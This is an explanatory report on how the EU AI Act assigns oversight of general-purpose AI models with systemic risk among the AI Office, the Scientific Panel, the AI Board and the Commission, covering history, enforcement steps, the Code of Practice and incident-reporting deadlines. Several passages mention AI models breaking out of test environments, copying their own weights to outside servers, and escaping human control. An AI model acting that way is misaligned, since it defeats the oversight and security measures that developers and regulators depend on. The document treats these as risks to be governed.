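# How the AI Office, the Scientific Panel and the European Commission share responsibility for systemic risk in general-purpose AI

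## The institutions, the models and the risks concerned

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the first recital of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended it. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products and the uses people make of them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists, for example, a ban on social scoring and strict requirements for software that sorts job applications or marks exams. Chapter V instead covers the general-purpose AI models underneath many of those products, and it places extra duties on the companies that develop the most capable ones.

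The Commission alone enforces Chapter V. Its AI Office does the supervisory work. A Scientific Panel of independent experts advises the Office and can warn it of danger. Member states supervise most AI systems through their own authorities but have only a supporting role for general-purpose models. This division of responsibility matters most when a model threatens large-scale harm. Someone then has to notice the danger, establish the facts with a company that may be on another continent, and decide whether to restrict a product that people use in 27 countries.

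### General-purpose AI models

Article 3(63), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can go into many different downstream systems or applications. Large language models are the usual example, since the same trained network can translate a letter, summarise a court judgment and write software. The definition contains no number, but the Commission's guidelines supply a rough threshold. According to *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, an announcement carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles, a model counts if it can generate language and its developer used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) to train it.

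A model is one component of a system, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. Dozens of unrelated companies may build their own products on the same model, and the Act calls these companies downstream providers. The provider of the model is the company or person that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether paid or free. The same duties apply to any company that offers its model to European customers, whether it is based in San Francisco or Paris.

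Some edge cases are less clear. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that maintains a guide to the Act, cites Recital 97, under which a company also counts as placing a model on the market if it only builds the model into its own product and sells that product in the Union. The Institute thinks the Act probably also applies to a company that sells its model only outside Europe if another firm brings a product built on that model into the Union, but says this has yet to be confirmed in practice.

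The definition also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. AI companies often work with a new model in-house for some time before releasing it, and the exception can lead to disputes over whether Chapter V applies during that time.

### Systemic risk

The legal meaning of "systemic risk" is similar to the everyday one, a danger to a whole system, but narrower. A risk must meet all of the several conditions in Article 3(65).

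A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those shown by the most advanced models. This standard therefore rises as the most advanced models improve. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market. That impact can come from the model's reach, or from harm to people's health or safety, to public security, to fundamental rights or to society at large, provided the harm has already happened or is "reasonably foreseeable". Finally, it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the provider through downstream companies to the people who use their products.

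A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working code to exploit them poses a systemic risk. The risk is specific to advanced capabilities because weaker models cannot do this reliably. An attacker with access could use the model to break into the networks of hospitals, banks and electricity companies, with easily foreseeable effects on public safety. The risk can also spread because the attacker can run many copies at once, the same flawed software sits on thousands of networks, and every product built on the model may offer another way to reach the capability. The effects need only be reasonably foreseeable, so the authorities can in principle act before any harm occurs.

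Cyberattacks are one of several systemic risks. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, lists models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, difficulty controlling models that act autonomously, and harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale. Whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk depends on where it comes from and how far it spreads. A recruitment tool that treats women unfairly is ordinarily a problem with one AI system, and the Act covers it under its rules for "high-risk" systems, a separate category based on what a system is used for. Discrimination becomes a systemic risk when it stems from the capabilities of an advanced model and spreads with that model through many products.

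In the same document the Commission says that models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, through their reach, their scalability or their scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks). This is slightly inconsistent with a definition tied to the most advanced capabilities. The Act addresses this by presuming that models trained with computation above a threshold have high-impact capabilities, and by letting the Commission designate other models with equivalent capabilities or impact. There is no numerical threshold for a "significant" impact, so much depends on the judgement of the people who apply the term.

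### The bodies involved

The European Commission is the EU's executive. The College of Commissioners, made up of one politician from each of the 27 member states, heads it and takes decisions collectively. Most officials below the College work in directorates-general, which are roughly the Commission's ministries.

The AI Office is part of the Commission, although its name suggests a separate agency. The Commission set it up within its directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology by a decision of 24 January 2024 (European Commission, 2024), and the Act treats any reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. When a Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen answered that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety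 unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

The Commission appointed the Scientific Panel's 60 experts in June 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, they serve renewable 24-month terms in a personal capacity, and most work at universities. They must be independent of every AI provider. They can give advice and issue alerts, but they cannot give orders to companies.

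The AI Board brings together representatives of the member states. The AI Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model, but the Board cannot veto the evaluation. The Office must also inform the Board of the formal steps that follow an alert from the Panel, and the Board may give the Commission its opinion on such an alert.

Market surveillance authorities are the national regulators that check whether AI systems comply with the Act, and each member state must have at least one. They cannot enforce Chapter V against model providers, but they can ask the Commission to use its powers when their own work requires it. If they cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because they lack information about the model inside it, they can ask the AI Office for that information. The Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

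Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments of July 2026 expand the AI Office's enforcement role. The Office now has the powers of a market surveillance authority over certain AI systems, and Articles 75a to 75d set the rules for inspections, commitments and penalties. These rules resemble the ones for models and use some of the same terms, but they form a separate procedure for systems.

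### The steps in order

The powers over providers of models stand mostly in one short run of articles. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as it has stood since July 2026, and in that text the order is as follows:

1. **Monitoring (Article 89).** The AI Office checks whether providers comply with the Act and keep to any approved code of practice they have joined. Downstream providers may send it complaints.
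2. **Qualified alert (Article 90).** The Scientific Panel may send the AI Office a reasoned warning about a model.
3. **Request for information (Article 91).** The Commission may demand documents and answers from the provider.
4. **Evaluation (Article 92).** The AI Office may test the model, or the Commission may appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission may demand access for that purpose, including to source code.
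5. **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission may require the provider to comply with its duties, to mitigate a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may also make a provider's own commitments binding.
6. **Fine (Article 101).** The Commission may fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A case need not pass through every step. The Commission can ask a provider for documents without an alert from the Panel, and it can fine a company for failing to answer even if the model has never been tested. But some steps depend on earlier ones. The AI Office can evaluate a model to find out whether the provider complies only if the information it has already gathered is insufficient, and a demand to mitigate a systemic risk requires an earlier evaluation that gave rise to "serious and substantiated concern".

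Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission may "request" that a provider supply information, give access to its model or carry out a measure. A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to do so risks a fine under Article 101, so these powers are stronger than the word "request" suggests.

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before making any formal demand, but the Act never requires one. In practice, talks began well before the formal powers took effect. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, an answer on its help site for the Act, the Commission says the AI Office had been holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers over the preceding year. It calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says it will continue them after August 2026 and perhaps intensify them. It reserves the formal powers for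 cases where these talks are not enough.

### The dates

Providers' duties began a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2025, every provider placing a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to meet the duties in Chapter V, such as adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. Many large companies use the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they meet their duties.

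The enforcement powers started on 2 August 2026, a year after Chapter V, because Article 113 staggers the Act's starting dates. Articles 88 to 94, which contain the powers of investigation and correction, are in Chapter IX and follow the Act's general starting date. The chapter on penalties applied from 2025, but Article 113 held back Article 101, on fines, so the power to fine started with the others. The article that creates the Scientific Panel has applied since August 2025, but Article 90, on alerts, has applied only since August 2026, two months after the Commission appointed the Panel's members.

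The July 2026 amendments did not change these dates, although they postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini stresses this difference in its advice to clients, because a company that had read only that the AI Act was delayed might assume that the rules on models were delayed too.

Under Article 111(3), a provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. The relevant date is when the provider first made the model available in the Union. A model released there in June 2025 therefore gets the extra two years, while a successor released that October had to comply immediately. Article 111(3) does not define when an updated version of an old model becomes a new one, and Wilson Sonsini advises providers to assess each model individually and document their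 reasoning. Leading companies tend to replace their top models within months, so the extension probably covers few of the models most likely to pose a systemic risk today.

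## 2021 to 2024: how the enforcement powers came to the Commission

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no rules for general-purpose models and left nearly all enforcement to the member states. It treated AI much as EU law treats toys or lifts. It sorted systems by their intended purpose, set requirements for the risky purposes and relied on national market surveillance authorities to check the products. A European Artificial Intelligence Board, chaired by the Commission, would have helped those authorities coordinate. A model that can translate letters and write software has no single intended purpose, so it had no obvious place in this scheme.

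### The Council's and the Parliament's positions

The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, had to agree on the law. The Council approved its negotiating position in December 2022, according to National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act*. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only days before. The Council's text covered general-purpose AI as a type of system. If others could use such a system for a high-risk purpose, some of the high-risk requirements would have applied to it once the Commission had set out the details in a later act. National authorities would still have enforced the rules.

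The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the summary in its *Artificial Intelligence Act* file. By then ChatGPT had changed the politics of the law, and an AFP report carried by Daily Sabah (2024) describes the EU as racing to finish it. The Parliament added duties for providers of "foundation models", then the usual term for large models that developers train on broad data and others adapt to many tasks.

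The Parliament also wanted a new body to oversee the law. According to Mondaq, it planned an AI Office with its own legal personality, which would "act in full independence". The member states would have steered the office through a management board that also included the Commission, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the EU agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity. Companies and other interested groups could have taken part through an advisory forum.

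This body would have resembled an ordinary EU agency, more independent than today's AI Office but weaker. Its main tasks would have been to coordinate national authorities, monitor foundation models and hold regular talks with their developers, while member states would have kept the power to fine. The final Act instead gave strong powers over models to a body inside the Commission.

### The dispute over foundation models

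Negotiations between the three institutions began on the day of the Parliament's vote and nearly failed in November 2023 over foundation models. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves and wanted the Act to regulate applications instead. They proposed that model developers follow codes of conduct, initially without sanctions for breaches. The French and German governments feared that binding rules would burden two young companies, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, before they could compete with American firms.

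There was a reasonable argument behind the commercial one, which was that a model's risk depends heavily on how it is used. The same model can help a pupil with homework or help a bank reject a loan, and a law that regulates uses can be stricter about the bank. The Parliament's negotiators answered that some dangers come from the model itself. If the Act had covered only applications, a small company that built a chatbot on someone else's model would have carried most of the legal burden, even though it could not retrain the model and often could not see how the developer had trained it.

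The institutions reached a provisional deal on the night of 8–9 December 2023. It set basic duties for all providers of general-purpose models and further duties for those whose models pose systemic risk. The deal kept part of the three governments' idea by letting providers use a code of practice to show that they comply, but the duties themselves are binding, and a provider that breaches them can be fined.

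The deal also moved enforcement for models from national authorities to the Commission. The reason given in Recital 162 of the Act is that central enforcement makes the best use of expertise at Union level. Few companies build the most advanced models, and each releases its model in all 27 member states at about the same time. If every member state had to judge the same model, each would need its own specialists in fields such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

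Christoph (2026) argues in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that has slowed the General Data Protection Regulation, which 27 national authorities enforce, some of them with too few resources. Later experience with the AI Act supports this argument. The Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025 partly because member states were late in designating the authorities that would supervise AI systems.

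### The decision of 24 January 2024

The Commission set up the AI Office before the Act became law. It adopted its decision on 24 January 2024, while the Parliament and the Council were still examining the December deal, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission prepares to establish future ‘European Artificial Intelligence Office’* (2024). It could do so because it can create its own departments without legislation, whereas the independent agency the Parliament had proposed would have needed a legal act.

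The National Law Review summarises the decision's main provisions. The Office works under the annual management plan of the directorate-general that houses it, and the decision did not change national authorities' powers over AI systems. The Office's degree of autonomy was apparently still a delicate subject inside the Commission at that point, though this comes second-hand from hackadayblog's *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024), a blog post about a Euractiv report.

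The member states unanimously approved the Act on 2 February 2024, after "months of fierce negotiations" (Munch, 2024, *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office*). On 29 May, the Commission announced that technology experts, lawyers and economists would staff the Office. The Parliament and the Council signed the Act on 13 June.

### What separates the AI Office from the Commission

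Article 88(1) of the final text, which RGPD's *Article 88* page reproduces in full, gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V". It requires the Commission to assign the work to the AI Office, but leaves the Commission free to decide how it organises itself. The two are therefore not separate authorities that check each other, although the text can suggest this by naming both, sometimes in the same sentence.

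Article 3(47) removes most of the apparent separation between the AI Office and the Commission by providing that the Act's references to the Office mean the Commission. The definition, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75* page quotes, describes the Office as "the Commission's function" of contributing to the implementation and supervision of the rules on AI. The Office therefore has no legal powers of its own. A provider that wants to challenge a demand drafted by the Office has to sue the Commission, and the Office cannot take the Commission to court for ignoring its advice.

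The AI Office is part of the Commission, and its staff read the documents, talk to the companies, run or commission the tests and draft the decisions. The Act does not specify who signs those decisions. That depends on the Commission's rules of procedure, under which the College of Commissioners may empower a single commissioner, or delegate power to a senior official, to adopt management or administrative measures.

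The Court of Justice of the European Union drew the boundary in two competition cases. In *AKZO Chemie* (1986) it accepted that one commissioner could order a company to submit to an investigation, because the order only prepares for a later decision. In *Commission v BASF* (1994) it held that the College itself must adopt a decision that finds an infringement and imposes a fine, including the reasons for it. The principle that commissioners decide together applies to all of the Commission's work, so the same boundary probably holds for the AI Act:

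- A commissioner or senior official can probably sign a request for information or for access to a model, since these only gather facts.
- A fine has to go to the College.
- A demand to withdraw a model, or a decision that makes a provider's commitments binding, probably has to go there as well. Neither is a fine, but both settle what a company may do with its product.

The Commission's Legal Service and other interested departments also comment on a draft decision before it reaches the College of Commissioners, which brings in people who do not work on AI. Trade officials could therefore object to a measure against an American company, even if the AI Office's engineers had no doubt about the danger. Some critics think a body independent of the Commission should make these decisions.

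### Who does what at each step

The table below describes the roles in the Act's own wording. For alerts, evaluations and measures, it draws on the European Commission's *Article 90*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* pages. "The Board" means the AI Board.

| Step | Who acts | Who advises or assists | Who must be informed or consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (Article 89) | The AI Office monitors providers. Downstream providers may complain. | No adviser named | Nobody |
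| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The Scientific Panel alerts the AI Office. The Commission may then use its powers "through the AI Office". | The Board may give the Commission an opinion on the alert. | The Board must be informed before the Commission uses its powers. |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission requests. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue first. | The Panel may ask the Commission to request information that the Panel needs. | The AI Office informs the Board, at least after an alert. |
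| Evaluation (Article 92) | The AI Office evaluates. The Commission may appoint experts to do so on its behalf, and requests access to the model. | Independent experts, who may come from the Panel | The AI Office must consult the Board first. |
| Measures (Article 93) | The Commission requests. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue first. | No adviser named | The AI Office informs the Board, at least after an alert. |
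| Binding commitments (Article 93(3)) | The provider offers. The Commission makes the commitments binding "by decision". | No adviser named | The AI Office informs the Board, at least after an alert. |
| Fine (Article 101) | The Commission imposes. | No adviser named | The Commission must hear the provider first, and tells the Board about fines as appropriate. |

The AI Act fairly consistently has the AI Office monitor, evaluate, talk to providers and keep the Board informed. The Commission makes the demands that a provider can be fined for ignoring, and it imposes the fine. In an evaluation, for example, the Office conducts the test, but the Commission requests access to the model.

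The Act's choice between naming the Commission and naming the AI Office is mainly useful as a guide to how formal a step is. Where the Act names the Commission, the company is usually facing a formal demand or a decision. Because of Article 3(47), a provider could hardly defeat a demand by arguing that the wrong one of the two had sent it. The Commission does not keep strictly to the distinction either. In its public answer about the powers that started in August 2026, it writes that the AI Office "may use these powers", and it includes fines and withdrawal among them.

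### The AI Board's part

A member state representative chairs the Board. The AI Office attends its meetings without a vote and provides its secretariat, so the Office helps prepare the agenda of the body it has to consult.

Evaluation is the only step in the table at which the Office must consult the Board before acting, and Article 92 sets no deadline for the Board's reply. The consultation lets governments raise concerns or share what their security services and research institutes know about a model.

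It is unclear when the AI Office must inform the Board of its enforcement measures. Article 90(2) requires it to inform the Board of "any measure according to Articles 91 to 94", which, read by itself, covers every request for information and every demand for mitigation. But the sentence is in an article about alerts from the Scientific Panel, directly after a sentence on what the Commission may do "upon such qualified alert", so the duty may exist only in cases that began with an alert. The Commission can also open a case without one. On the narrower reading, it could then demand documents from a provider, or even the withdrawal of a model, with no duty under Article 90 to tell the governments represented on the Board. It would be sensible for the Office to inform them anyway, since it needs the help of national authorities in other parts of its work.

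### What national authorities may do

In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, Marcelin (2026) calls the overall arrangement a hybrid enforcement model, in which the member states and the Commission share the work. National market surveillance authorities sometimes cannot supervise an AI system properly without knowing about the AI model inside it.

Suppose a German authority is investigating a recruitment tool that ranks women below equally qualified men. The company that sells the tool blames the model, which it bought from an American provider. The German authority cannot enforce Chapter V against that provider, but it can involve the Commission in a few ways.

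Article 75(3) lets a market surveillance authority ask the AI Office for information about a general-purpose AI model that it has been unable to get, and the Office must answer within 30 days. The authority has to show that it made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself, and it must keep what it receives confidential. The Office decides which information is relevant, so the authority may get less than it wanted.

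Article 88(2) goes further by letting the authority ask the Commission to use its powers, including requests for information, evaluations and measures, against the model's provider. The request must be proportionate and necessary for the authority's tasks. The article sets no deadline and does not oblige the Commission to agree or to explain a refusal.

Article 75(2) adds a rule for general-purpose AI systems that people can use directly for a high-risk purpose, such as a chatbot that an employer uses to sort job applications. If national authorities have sufficient reason to think such a system breaks the rules, they must work with the AI Office to evaluate it, and must inform the Board and the other national authorities.

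Members of the public may also have an indirect way to prompt Commission action. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected infringement of the Act, and the authority must take the complaint into account. The Future of Life Institute points out that the article on complaints does not limit them to AI systems. On its reading, a person could complain to a national authority about a model, and the authority could then ask the Commission to act under Article 88(2). The Institute accepts that this has yet to be confirmed in practice, and the authority would still have to connect the request to its own tasks.

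### What the Omnibus changed in 2026

The Omnibus of July 2026 did not amend Article 3(47), Articles 88 to 94 or Article 101, so the powers over providers of general-purpose AI models are still the ones that the Parliament and the Council agreed in 2024.

It did change the rules on codes of practice. The original Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, which a committee of member-state representatives votes on in draft. The European Parliament and Council removed this option, arguing that the codes have limited legal effect. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. Member states can still comment but no longer have a formal vote. Article 89 still refers to "approved" codes, presumably because nobody updated the wording.

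The larger change was to the AI Office's powers over AI systems, which the Omnibus made exclusive and widened. Under the original Article 75, the Office had these powers when the same company had developed both the system and the model underneath. According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, they now cover systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. They also cover AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, a category from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

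Under this rule, the AI Office is responsible for ChatGPT because it runs on OpenAI's own models. If a Dutch company builds a medical chatbot on the same model, the Dutch authorities remain responsible for the chatbot. The same is true of a Dutch employer that uses ChatGPT to choose staff, because the AI Office's exclusive competence covers users of a system only if they belong to the provider's own group. Some systems are exempt from the rule even if they come from the model's developer, including AI in products such as medical devices, AI in critical infrastructure, AI for courts, and certain police, border control and banking systems.

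The Office received stronger powers over these systems than the Commission has over models. Under Article 75a, its officials may enter a company's premises in the Union, examine and copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive but may not question whether the inspection is necessary. Article 75c adds periodic penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day it fails to comply.

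Articles 91 to 93 contain nothing similar. The Commission could send inspectors to a company's Dublin office to investigate its chatbot, but not to investigate the model behind it. Article 75a(8) restricts the use of the information to "the purpose of this Regulation", and the rules on models are in the same regulation. The Office therefore seems able to use evidence from a lawful inspection of a system in a case about the model, although a company would very likely contest this. The recitals allow the use of information from an AI Act case in a Digital Services Act case, or the reverse, only if the company agrees.

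The new articles also differ from the older ones in which body they name. In cases about systems, the AI Office itself "shall adopt a decision" on non-compliance and may impose fines, while the Act assigns these tasks to the Commission in cases about models. Because Article 3(47) still applies, decisions in both kinds of case come from the same institution. The Omnibus is also internally inconsistent, since Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for checking certain high-risk systems before they go on sale, but the recital that explains this names the Commission.

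National authorities gained a clearer right to an answer from the AI Office. If one of them suspects an infringement by a system that the Office supervises, it can send a reasoned request, and the Office must reply within four months on whether it will act. The Office must also notify the authority for the affected market before restricting or withdrawing such a system. Article 88(2), under which national authorities can ask the Commission to investigate a model, gives them neither assurance. An authority worried about a chatbot is therefore guaranteed an answer within four months only if it complains about the chatbot as a system.

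Businesses also have to choose where to complain. On its page *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the European Commission invites complaints from downstream providers who believe that a model's provider has broken its duties. PPC Land reports that complaints about AI systems the Office supervises go through a separate tool. A company may not know at first whether its problem lies in the model or in the product around it.

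All this gives the Office much more to supervise. In its proposal of November 2025, the Commission estimated that the new tasks would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work. Fifty-three is more than a third of the Office's staff of about 140. Christoph warns that the new tasks add to an existing staff shortage, and cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the Office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the number of posts depends on the EU's annual budget.

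## From August 2025: providers' duties and what the AI Office learns from them

Under the AI Act, the company that developed a model has the first duty to notice a systemic risk. Most of what the AI Office knows about the most advanced models comes from documents that providers produce to meet duties that have applied since August 2025. The Office can also talk directly to a provider and hear from its customers and employees, but these sources usually give only partial information.

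### Which models fall under the stricter duties

Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses training computation as a substitute. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so counts as a model with systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. That is a hundred times the threshold at which the Commission's guidelines treat a language model as general-purpose. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission can amend the criteria through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, as the technology develops.

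Computation is a crude measure of danger, but a company can usually tell before training starts whether a model will cross the threshold, because a large training run takes months of planning and many chips. Article 52 therefore requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the text reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*.

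The European Commission takes this to include models still in development. Its answer on the start of enforcement says that providers must notify the Commission when they "know they are developing" one of the most advanced models. A provider might invoke the exception for research models and argue that it need not notify the Commission until a release is close. The Commission's reading fits the words "will be met" better, but it is not final. The Commission's *General FAQ* says, about its guidelines on these rules, that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

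A provider can also contest the presumption. With its notification, it may submit arguments that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, according to *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.52*, a summary of the article by the compliance vendor The Art of Service. For instance, a company might show that it trained a large model inefficiently and that the model performs far below the leading ones. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model keeps its classification.

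If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that nobody has notified, it can designate the model. It can also designate a model below the threshold whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The provider may later ask for a reassessment, but it needs objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

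The threshold may soon cover too many models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter made this point in a July 2025 statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the stricter rules, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, and explore criteria based on capabilities.

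A fixed computation threshold can also miss models. A developer with a more efficient training method may reach dangerous capabilities below the threshold and see no reason to notify anyone, because the presumption does not apply. The Commission can still designate such a model, but someone has to bring it to the Commission's attention first.

### The four duties

Article 55(1) adds four duties to the ones that apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* gives the first two in the wording of the Act, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the others. The provider must:

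1. evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
2. assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources;
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, without undue delay;
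4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate security.

The second duty covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling and using it. A model can cause harm before any customer has access to it, for example by breaking out of a test environment while the developer's staff are working with it. The fourth duty exists because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, can run the model without the provider's safeguards.

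The Act does not specify which tests a provider must run, how much risk is acceptable or how many days "without undue delay" allows. The Code of Practice fills in these details, and European harmonised standards may do so later. *Article 55*, an online guide to the provision, explains that a provider that follows neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

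### The Code of Practice

Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is only for the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. CSET judged that the safety chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time.

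Signing the Code does not guarantee that a company complies with the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) state at the outset of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could therefore, in principle, find that a signatory had followed every measure in the Code but left a serious risk unaddressed.

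The chapter names four systemic risks that signatories must examine for their models:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks arise if a model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack more destructive.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
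- Harmful manipulation means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Companies must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to fundamental rights, public health or democratic processes. They have more discretion over these because the Code describes how to find them but leaves the conclusions to the company.

### The framework

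Each signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework, its standing policy for managing systemic risk. For each of the four named risks, the framework defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For cyber offence, for instance, a company might place a model that can exploit known flaws in one tier and a model that can break into a well-defended network on its own in the next. The framework describes the safeguards that the company would need at each tier.

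It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the company must explain its assumptions. These forecasts are probably among the most useful information the AI Office receives, since it can learn from them months in advance which company to talk to and about what.

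The company must finalise its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before the release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. A company with its first such model could therefore send the framework as late as about a week before the release. The company must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works.

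Under the Code, a company must also protect against theft by stating which attackers its security should withstand. These must include insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. The Code describes such a group as comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Its definition of insiders includes AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company. Foreign intelligence services are not on the minimum list, but a company must add any other attackers it expects.

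### The model report

The model report is the main document the AI Office receives about an individual model. It describes how the company developed the model, what the model can do and how people are likely to use it. It also contains the company's argument that the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold, and the company's plans for the model over the next six months.

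The Code requires signatories to report the results of all tests that matter for understanding the systemic risks and to explain how they ran and scored those tests. They must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. Officials can then see, for example, whether a model failed a hacking task because it lacked the skill or because the testers set the task up badly.

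The report is due by the time the company places the model on the market. The company may send it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company provides an interim report without delay. Providers of the most capable models must generally update their reports at least every six months. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier safety argument, it must repeat the risk assessment and finish updating the report before releasing the change.

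The company does not have to wait for the AI Office to agree before it goes ahead with a model, so these requirements do not amount to a licence. The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, applies them to the model and decides whether to proceed. Under the Code, it may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and where necessary restrict, delay or withdraw it. By the time officials read the company's reasoning and can object to it, customers will often already be using the model.

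### Incident reports

The Code sets fixed deadlines for what the Act requires "without undue delay". They run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start them.

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
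| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Companies have longer to report a death than a power cut, presumably because an infrastructure failure may still be spreading when the report arrives. The first report covers basic facts, such as what happened, who was harmed and what the company has done about it, and the analysis of causes can follow later. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. MLex (2025) reported in November that the Commission had published a template for these reports.

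The deadlines are precise, but companies have a good deal of room for judgement. Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers. The provider may learn of the attack from the news and need time to connect it with one of its customers. A company that searches its records less carefully will make the connection later, so its five-day deadline will also start later. The Code's instructions to check police and media reports, social media and incident databases are meant to prevent this.

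The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered. For example, the Code includes cybersecurity breaches as a separate type of harm but does not specify how large a breach must be to count as serious. The Act's own definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), does not list such breaches separately.

Another gap is that the Code sets no deadline for reporting near misses, which it defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If a model tries to copy itself to an outside server and a security filter stops it, the company must consider whether the attempt undermines its safety argument. But the AI Office may hear of the attempt only when the company next updates its model report.

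### Who signed

Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Several of the others are smaller companies that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how much of the relevant industry has signed.

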